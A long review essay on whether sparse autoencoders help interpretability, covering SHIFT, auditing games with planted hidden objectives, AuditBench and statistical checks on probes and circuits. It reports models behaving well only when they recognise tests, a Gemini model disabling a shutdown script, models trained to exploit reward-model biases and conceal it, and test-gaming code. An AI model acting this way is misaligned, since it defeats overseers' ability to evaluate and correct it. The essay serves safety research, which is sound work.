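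Marks had already described this problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024). Suppose two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ give the same answer on every input that researchers can label:

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D_a$$

On a wider set of inputs $D$, one classifier is right more often than the other, and researchers have to work out which without seeing any labelled examples on which the two disagree. For instance, one might judge whether statements are true and the other whether intelligent people would believe them. If researchers can label only statements that people judge correctly, the two classifiers will agree on every labelled statement. A probe trained on these labels may learn either concept, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy on similar statements.

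Marks and his co-authors tried an easier version with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They turned it into a classifier meant to predict people's professions from their biographies, but in the training data gender and profession always went together. The classifier learned mostly gender. On balanced test data, it predicted gender with 87 percent accuracy and profession with 62 percent.

They then found the 67 SAE latents that contributed most to the classifier's answers, looked at the texts that activated them, and judged that 55 of the latents were about gender. Ablating those 55 raised the accuracy on profession to 89 percent, and retraining the classifier's final layer on the same biased data raised it to 93 percent. This was as good as a classifier trained on balanced data, although they used no labels that separated gender from profession. They called the method SHIFT.

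A commenter objected that the SAEs and their interpretations relied on a general collection of text, which would include many examples that separate gender from profession. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, because some latents were active only on female pronouns. He could not have ruled out that such a latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis would be crazy.

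A simpler baseline was more damaging, as later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still argues that interpretability could solve problems of this kind when almost no other method has a chance. His argument is reasonable, because deleting a few telltale words could not separate truth from human opinion.

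But Marks also expected SHIFT to fail on that example. If one latent represented truth and another represented what intelligent people believe, both would be active on the same statements, so reading those statements would not distinguish them. Researchers would have replaced a difficult question about the model with an equally difficult one about its latents. He hoped they could eventually identify a latent by its role in a circuit, or find practical problems where the latents are easier to tell apart.

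The benchmarks in the earlier studies provide little evidence about problems like these. The closest is SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, in which researchers also ablate gender latents from a biased classifier. But Chanin advised researchers to stop using it because scores fell as the SAEs trained. The test also selects latents by their association with gender, which requires the kind of labels that Marks's problem rules out. So Marks is right that the benchmarks largely missed the use he cares about most, but we also have very little evidence that SAEs would succeed at it.

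### Does the missing-data problem arise in practice?

One commenter asked Marks whether he really expected researchers to lack the necessary data, since interpretability takes a lot of work and researchers could probably create data that isolate the problem with the same effort.

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team described a relevant case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. More realistic tests are hard to create, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about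 8 percent.

That figure may be misleading because the direction might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

The case suggests that the missing-data problem is real, but it doesn't favour SAEs. The researchers obtained the direction by comparing activations on only two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and SAEs did no better. DeepMind's team says that when it was working on SAEs in 2024, it would certainly have predicted that they would make steering against such an abstract concept easier. The case also partly supports the sceptical commenter, because two prompts isolated the concept well enough to be useful even though the researchers could not easily create realistic tests.

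*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that addressed the same problem during training. They fine-tuned models on data in which every example contained a misleading cue and tried, without changing the data, to stop the models from learning it. After several failed attempts, they found they could do this by ablating the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. Both sides have therefore worked on Marks's problem, and such projects test his claim more directly than the probing contests did.

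### Complete, approximate or merely useful

How much the benchmarks matter also depends on what people want from interpretability. The most ambitious goal is a complete account of a model's computation. Marks describes a plan called enumerative safety, which is to make such an account exhaustive and accurate enough that researchers could use it to check the model for danger. He had not realised how many people valued SAEs as a step towards this plan, and he agrees that they should now be much less optimistic about SAEs.

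Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, still argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Without one, they have to add print statements and guess at the problem from limited output. A debugger can also reveal mistaken assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao adds that if researchers understand why a safety method works, they can better judge whether it will keep working on very different future models.

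Gao wants to judge this research by strict measurements rather than by its immediate usefulness. For example, researchers could replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their written explanations, and check whether the model still performs well. He says all existing methods score exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

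As evidence of progress, Gao points to circuits his team found in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. These circuits explain some behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the team replaced everything outside them with averages over the whole training distribution, not just over prompts for the task. However, randomly chosen neurons in these models were much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The comparison with GPT-2 is also imperfect because GPT-2 was not trained to be interpretable, although Gao thinks his team could extend its methods to existing models.

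One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible, because an AI system contains far more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Even a fully reliable answer to a single question, the commenter argued, would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would settle for answers that are more robust but not fully reliable, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter defended the project, arguing that training or selecting models with an imperfect signal favors models that evade it. In this commenter's view, a deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the underlying problem.

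Nanda has moved from hoping for complete understanding to wanting something approximate. In July 2025 he discussed this change with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whose summary suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help, alongside other safety methods. Random gaps would be tolerable for many purposes, but the method would fail if a model's dangerous thoughts were hidden in the remaining 10 percent. Marks also wants approximate understanding. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague version should be useful already.

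DeepMind's team went further and now judges its research by results on today's models. For each long-term goal, it chooses a proxy task that researchers can score now and that should track progress towards the goal. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether others can discover it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. When it investigated why a Gemini model had disabled a script meant to shut it down, it began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. A clearer prompt solved the problem, so the team never needed to examine the activations.

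The team adopted this approach partly because of its experience with SAEs. In early 2024, it worked on reconstructing activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. It made progress but could not say how accurate a reconstruction needed to be or what a better score would make possible. Its members believe they learned far more once they tried to use SAEs for practical tasks.

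Proxy tasks can also mislead. DeepMind's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, accepts that judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric is appealing, but calls the approach "quietly broken". A commenter on DeepMind's essay objected that scientists can rarely predict how an important discovery will be used, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work in this way.

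The probing results therefore matter to these groups for different reasons. Someone who wants a complete account would worry less about an SAE underperforming a linear probe than about its reconstruction losing information. Someone who wants a monitor for harmful requests can use the linear probe. Those who want approximate understanding are in between, because an SAE could be a poor monitor and still help them understand the model.

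### What failure would SAE defenders accept?

A defense of SAEs would be very weak if it could dismiss any negative result as a test of the wrong property. SAE defenders' positions differ in how easily evidence could count against them.

Marks agrees that poor reconstructions and unclear latents count against SAEs, and that strong baselines should make people less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He wrote in April 2024, before the negative results, that a rough understanding of models might already be enough for safety applications, so he did not invent this view to excuse those results. If rough understanding kept failing on well-chosen tasks, he would have to conclude that interpretability is not very useful.

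It is hard to decide which tasks are well chosen. Marks criticised other researchers' choices but admitted that he had mostly shared his own ideas in private comments and messages. Nanda and another commenter asked him for suggestions. Until Marks publishes a list of tasks and says what result would disappoint him, other researchers cannot easily hold him to his view. The best candidate so far is removing a misleading cue without labelled data, if the task cannot be solved by deleting a few words.

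The argument for using SAEs for discovery could also be wrong, but the benchmarks that prompted it can't show that. If simpler methods found as many correct and useful concepts as SAEs with the same resources, Peng and colleagues would have no reason to prefer SAEs.

Gao's programme is the hardest to refute in the near future. It scores zero on the strictest measures, but he treats this as room for progress. He admits that complete understanding may be impossible, yet he gives no date or score at which he would give up. One of his supporters would call a research direction promising if it might produce results after ten years of work, possibly with a lot of help from AI. Failure on a practical task this year would therefore be weak evidence against the programme, though researchers could check whether its measures improve over those ten years.

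DeepMind's rule for choosing a proxy task is that success should make researchers believe they have made progress towards their real goal. Researchers also need to ask beforehand whether failure would change their minds. Smith and colleagues predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better than dense ones, but after seeing the results, they became less confident that even good SAEs would have this advantage. Marks publicly raised the same doubt only after they had published. If both had written down beforehand how often they expected a good SAE to fail the test, readers would know how much a failure should count.

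## Do SAEs help when nobody knows what to look for?

Discovery is harder to score than detection because researchers have to know the right answer to judge whether a tool helped, but whoever uses the tool must not know it. Researchers usually solve this by having one group plant a secret in a model while others try to find it.

### The auditing game

Marks and other Anthropic researchers described a contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden goal, and four teams that did not know the goal investigated the model. The goal was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such biases, including a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these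 biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Marks later said that a good baseline for this game is semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact wording. An auditor who noticed that the model kept recommending films could search its training data for texts about AI systems and film recommendations, and might find a document that explains the bias.

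Semantic search works only if auditors have the training data and the data describe the secret. The data might not describe a goal that a model picked up by trial and error. But Anthropic's SAE had a similar advantage, because its training data included the same invented documents.

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

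Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. This is the most favourable result for interpretability from the auditing experiments. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the result may not apply to other secrets.

### A promising latent in a public copy

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The copy also exploited biases left out of its later training examples, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. After further training in concealment, it almost never confessed under automated questioning.

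They also tried having the model write the user's next message and having it complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These less direct methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples in the original game, but they almost never worked on the copy.

An SAE gave a more promising result. The researchers used a public SAE for the ordinary version of Llama, so the SAE had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each latent's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training datasets, and examined the 20 most active latents. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, urging people to vote or writing a number with an unnecessary decimal point. It was also active on the invented documents.

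This is good evidence that the model represented these behaviours as related, but weak evidence that an auditor would have found the connection. The researchers already knew the goal when they examined the latents. In the ordinary model, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so someone relying on a standard description would probably have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not ask anyone who didn't know the goal to search for it, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped.

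### Getting a model to finish the sentence

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The team included people on both sides of the argument about SAE benchmarks, among them Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Marks. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word. The second followed an extra instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The third always answered as though the user were a woman, or always as though the user were a man.

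A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for, so the task was only partly open-ended. In the baseline condition, it read one prompt and the audited model's response. In other conditions, it also got the output of a tool, such as descriptions of SAE latents.

Hundreds of latents can be active on a single response, and many of them are active on almost any text. The researchers therefore ranked latents by

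$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active on text in general. With natural logarithms, a latent that is active on half of all tokens has its activation multiplied by 0.69, whereas one that is active on one token in 10,000 has it multiplied by 9.2. The ranking therefore favours latents that are unusual as well as strong.

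On ordinary prompts, SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. So did the logit lens, used here to list the next tokens that a middle-layer activation would make most likely. As a control, the researchers took the same kind of information from the model before it learned the secret. This did not help the auditor and was sometimes misleading. The only exception was the model with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The tools were therefore mostly detecting something that training had added, which the automated interpretation scores in earlier studies could not establish.

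But prefilling, a much simpler method, worked better. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the auditor questioned the models directly, prefilling methods revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time. SAEs and the logit lens helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Almost no method worked well on the secret word when the auditor asked directly, although prefilling did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

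An earlier draft of the study was more favourable to the tools that read activations. In that version, the researchers trained the models that hid a secret word or the user's gender only on data about the secret and concealing it. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even on unrelated text, and made the tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. Other tests that plant a behaviour through narrow training could exaggerate the value of SAEs in the same way.

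### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* compares tools on many more secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the combinations gave 56 models.

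The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per attempt. With only an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time.

The three best tools all used a helper model to write varied prompts. One collected the tested model's continuations of plain text, another had the tested model write the user's messages, and the third prefilled its answers. They raised the success rate to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent, respectively. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent rarely used them well by itself. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

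An SAE did clearly help on one of the models that had learned to be sceptical of laws that regulate AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded 15 times with the prefilling tool, 15 times with the text-completion tool, and 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so the improvement from the SAE is probably larger than usual.

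The SAEs' poor performance may be partly due to the agent that interpreted their output. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have recognized these latents as a clue.

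Another difficulty is that the SAE tool used activations from 50 generic prompts. A bias towards Russia might appear only when someone discusses foreign policy, and the latents for it might well be inactive on other text. With an SAE, auditors don't have to name a concept in advance, but they still have to run the model on text where the concept matters. Tools that generate many different prompts address this problem, which may explain why they did so well.

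### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested interpretability tools on unexpected behaviours from ordinary use. Its four authors include Marks and Kantamneni, who co-led the study of SAE probes on 113 datasets.

In one example, someone asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma's explanation wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names seem to have caused most of the errors.

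Karvonen and colleagues used an automated system to find thousands of such cases and run 5 to 15 experiments on each. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the numbers changed the frequency by about 83 points.

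A second AI agent, usually based on Claude Opus 4.8, judged how likely each claim was to be true. As a baseline, it read only the conversation. In other conditions, it could also query a tool that reads activations up to five times. With the SAE, each query returned descriptions of the 15 most active latents at up to 32 tokens. The other tools were activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which write a free-form description of an activation.

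None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents based on models from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

The tools' output often changed the agent's answers, but it misled the agent about as often as it helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but they almost never connected the two. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. Descriptions of SAE latents are even less likely to include one, because each latent is described separately and without reference to the prompt.

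This is strong evidence that these tools add little when someone wants to judge a proposed cause. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the researchers gave the agent each possible cause and so could not measure whether a tool would help suggest one that nobody had considered. They also barred the agent from intervening on activations, which would have let it approximate the experiment instead of predicting the result.

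Karvonen and colleagues' method for finding the causes may be a bigger challenge to SAE defenders. Their investigator suggested possible causes and tested them by editing prompts, without looking at activations, for about one or two dollars per behaviour. Some of its explanations are probably incomplete or wrong, but the effects of the edits were measured. Anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour with an SAE should first find out what this method can do.

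### Removing a cue without labels

In Marks's SHIFT experiment, a classifier that was meant to recognise professions from biographies had mostly learned gender. Correcting this would normally require labels, but SHIFT relied instead on a person's judgement of which SAE latents were about gender.

The rival method deletes gendered words, such as "she" and "his", from the biographies. The comparison is fair because this method also relies on a person's knowledge of gender instead of labels. It doesn't require an SAE or access to activations.

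The success of word deletion made Marks less confident in SHIFT, but not in the argument for it. He thinks the impressive part was removing the gender cue once people knew about it, not discovering that the classifier used it, which he is not sure interpretability helps with. He knows of only one other technique that can remove a cue without labels that isolate it, the concept bottleneck network, which bases its answers on a list of named concepts. Word deletion can evidently do this too, at least for cues that depend on a few words.

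But the biographies were the main demonstration that the method works, and without them the argument is mostly a prediction. A harder test could use a cue that no list of words captures. For example, if every well-argued essay in a training set also had a confident tone, a grader might learn to reward confidence. Deleting words couldn't remove the tone, but a person might recognise an SAE latent for it.

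### Flaws in datasets

SAEs can also reveal problems in the data used to train and test classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples while comparing probes. In one, a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that mainly responded to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A classifier trained on this dataset could therefore score well without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

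An ordinary logistic regression probe revealed the same flaw. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation.

The other dataset, CoLA, contains English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. The researchers read these sentences and found that the labels were often wrong. Logistic regression again found much the same kind of errors. To estimate how common they were, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 percent of them. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 percent of the labels, so the language models may have been too strict.

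The latent seemed to have one advantage over logistic regression, which was that it agreed with the language models more often on the sentences with apparently wrong labels. However, all the methods were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall. That means that if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a latent that does 30 points better on those sentences must do about 10 points worse on the rest. A classifier can also do well on mislabelled sentences by fitting the original labels badly. One that reproduced every original label would get all the mislabelled sentences wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

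The baselines had an advantage too, because the researchers examined them after learning from the SAE what to look for. Noticing that a probe responds to punctuation is much easier if you already suspect it. Smith and colleagues say that SAE latents let them quickly find the misleading patterns in their data on harmful requests, though they could plausibly have found them without SAEs given more time. SAEs may therefore save time even when they find nothing that another method would miss, but nobody measured the time saved. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that an SAE can separate several patterns that a linear probe may mix together in its single direction.

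### Hypotheses about text

The best result for SAEs comes from a different use, finding patterns in large collections of text. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a method that Movva and co-workers published in 2025. The researchers start with texts and an outcome for each, such as news headlines and the engagement each received. They turn each text into an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, and train an SAE on these vectors. They select the latents that best predict the outcome and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks.

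Movva and co-workers compared the SAE method with selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, prompting a language model to propose hypotheses, and older techniques that group texts by topic or count short phrases. The SAE method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than these baselines did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

SAEs may do well here because they give researchers a long list of candidate patterns to test on the entire collection of headlines. A language model asked to explain why some headlines succeed has to find a pattern in the headlines it is given, and may miss a weak one spread across thousands.

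The comparison still calls for caution, because the method's own developers ran it and language models have improved a lot since. Peng, Movva and colleagues also mention studies that used SAEs for model diffing, which means finding out how two models differ. In one, a larger model handled archaic spellings in historical texts better than a smaller one. But a 2026 paper by Kempf and co-workers, including Nanda and Conmy, is titled *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, so the advantage over plain prompting may not extend to that task.

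These are also mostly discoveries about text rather than about the model that produced the activations. If headlines about a subject do get more clicks, the hypothesis is correct whether or not the embedding model uses the latent for that subject. Movva's result therefore supports using SAEs for social science more directly than it supports using them to find hidden goals.

Some of the discoveries do bear on safety. Movva and co-workers also used SAEs to study data that developers use to train chatbots, in which people choose between two answers from a language model. They found that people in one dataset often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training on the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not say whether simpler methods would have found the same preferences.

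### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic frequently uses SAEs and similar tools for its system cards, the reports it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. In the best-known result, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but SAEs did no better at this than a direction computed from two prompts. The experiment did not really test discovery, because the researchers could already name the concept and write prompts about it.

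Other system cards use the tools to describe what a model believed. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues cite the claim that a model saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. They argue that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it seen doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The tools did not help an agent judge much simpler causal claims, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such statements as "suggestive evidence" until an intervention confirms them.

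Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of these case studies lack the obvious baseline of someone reading the conversation without the tools. A latent for concealment adds little if the model writes that it is about to hide its mistakes, but could be an important warning if the model writes nothing of the kind. A reader of the case study usually cannot tell which happened. They suggest that system cards separate what was visible in the conversation from what only the tools revealed.

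They still think the tools can be valuable, partly because system cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which models may represent more distinctly than an ordinary coding mistake. That is plausible but untested. Anthropic also makes unexpected discoveries without looking inside its models. For its assessment of Claude 4, it built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once. In tests, the agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found the "spiritual bliss" state described in Claude 4's system card, although people had to read many transcripts to pick out such findings.

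### How many discoveries survive a strong baseline?

SAEs clearly beat a serious set of alternatives in only one of these uses, generating hypotheses from text. In the original auditing game, they were useful alongside semantic search. Elsewhere, a simpler method did as well or better. These results are not independent, since Marks helped with most of the auditing experiments and several used the same public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. But he is also among those with the most reason to want interpretability to succeed at auditing.

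The SAEs often gave an auditor useful information, and the control with untrained secrets shows that this information came from the model. But the planted secrets were also easy to uncover without access to the model's internals. SAE defenders can reasonably argue that questioning will become less effective as models get better at concealment, so tools that read activations will matter more.

*AuditBench* offers an early test of this argument, and the result is discouraging. Its hardest models learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so the simple methods lost most of their advantage. But tools that use the model's internals made the agent's results worse than chat alone, by 3.8 points on average.

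## Which statistical standards have been proposed, and would they help?

Researchers found many of the problems described so far only by running an extra comparison, with a random network, a new set of prompts or a stronger baseline. Critics want such checks to be routine and have proposed several standards borrowed from statistics and other sciences. These standards catch different mistakes, and some of the studies that promote them have statistical problems too.

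### The salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis to look for parts of its brain that responded to the people's emotions. They found some, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) reports a similar result for a language model. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some did, with p-values below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.) A simple probe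 on this untrained network also predicted the opinion better than chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests 50 directions in each of 12 layers, which makes 600 tests. If none of the directions has anything to do with sentiment, about

$$600 \times 0.05 = 30$$

of them will still have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, and keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent or less.

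A correction like this would probably remove the correlations in the random BERT, which the researchers deliberately left uncorrected. It would not remove the probe's success, because that effect is real. As in Heap's experiment, the random network gives each word a consistent pattern, and the probe can learn from the labels which patterns go with favourable reviews. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network itself had learned about sentiment.

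*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or on a failure to correct for many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe for a concept that the model encodes in some other way.
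- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by taking a successful probe as proof that the model computes the concept.

Ordinary statistical corrections help mainly with estimation error. They matter a great deal for SAEs, because testing a dictionary of 73,728 latents at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce almost 3,700 false positives. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0000007, which would rule out many real but weak relationships. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) call for multiple-testing methods suited to screening thousands of neurons in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of their field.

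*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies one such method, knockoffs. For each latent, it creates an artificial copy that relates to the other latents in the same way but has no connection of its own with the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it does clearly better than its copy. The method limits the average share of false discoveries over many uses, in this case to 10 percent. The paper says researchers can report that at most 10 percent of their 129 discoveries are false, but the share in that particular set could be higher.

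The paper presents this as a way to find "genuine computational features", but even with false discoveries controlled, the test only shows that a latent is associated with a label. The "Stark" latent that Heap and colleagues found in a random network could easily pass if the label were whether a text mentions someone called Stark.

### Testing against random networks

The dead-salmon paper's own remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks too. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones. The p-value is

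$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however much better the trained network does. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, and one below 0.01 requires at least 100.

Combining this test with Bonferroni's correction takes much more computation as the number of tests grows. With 600 tests, a researcher would need 11,999 random networks before any p-value could be as low as 0.05/600. The researcher could instead compare the best of the 600 scores in the trained network with the best of the 600 in each random one, which takes less computation. Each random network then has the same number of chances to produce a high score by chance as the trained network, and 20 random networks may be enough.

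The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. On film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closer. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M and copies that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, and probes on the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference was clearly significant by the final layers.

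BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the film-review result. Each probe had 768 weights and only about 900 training sentences, so overfitting could have hidden a real difference. The paper notes that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test still contain that information, but much of it comes from the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training added, which is usually what researchers want to make claims about.

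Routinely repeating analyses on models with random weights would have exposed the problem with Guided Backpropagation, whose saliency maps barely changed when the weights were random. It would also have cast doubt on the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP layer, since random MLP weights gave an even stronger effect. And it would have shown that high interpretability scores don't prove a large model has learned the concepts its latents describe.

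One objection is that a random network may be too easy to beat. If a probe for deception does far better on a trained model than on random ones, it may be using tone, topic or grammar, which the trained model also represents better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar" and lists other null models for more specific questions. Researchers can randomize only some layers, use a checkpoint from early in training, or shuffle the labels.

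Researchers can also rotate the activations randomly, which is a good null for claims about single neurons. If the neurons are no easier to label than the same number of random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, a readable neuron is not evidence that neurons are special. Rotation is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn the rotated direction and score the same.

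No choice of null model solves non-identifiability. If a model has two pathways that are each enough to produce an answer, a circuit with either one will beat any random circuit. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. It also shows that switching a pathway on can reveal what ablation misses. If researchers force one of the two pathways to send its signal when the input does not call for it, the output changes. A circuit containing only the other pathway would not predict that change.

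### How much does a circuit depend on the sample?

Statisticians almost always report how much an estimate would vary with another sample, but most circuit studies present a single diagram. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much these diagrams vary.

They studied edge attribution patching, a popular family of automatic methods. These methods estimate a connection's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. This avoids patching each connection separately, which would require a run of the model for every connection and prompt. The methods then average each connection's estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages.

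The researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and searched for a circuit in each one. They compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in at least one of them}}$$

They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The table shows averages over GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

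| What changed | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their connections if their index is 0.561, and about 89 percent if it is 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

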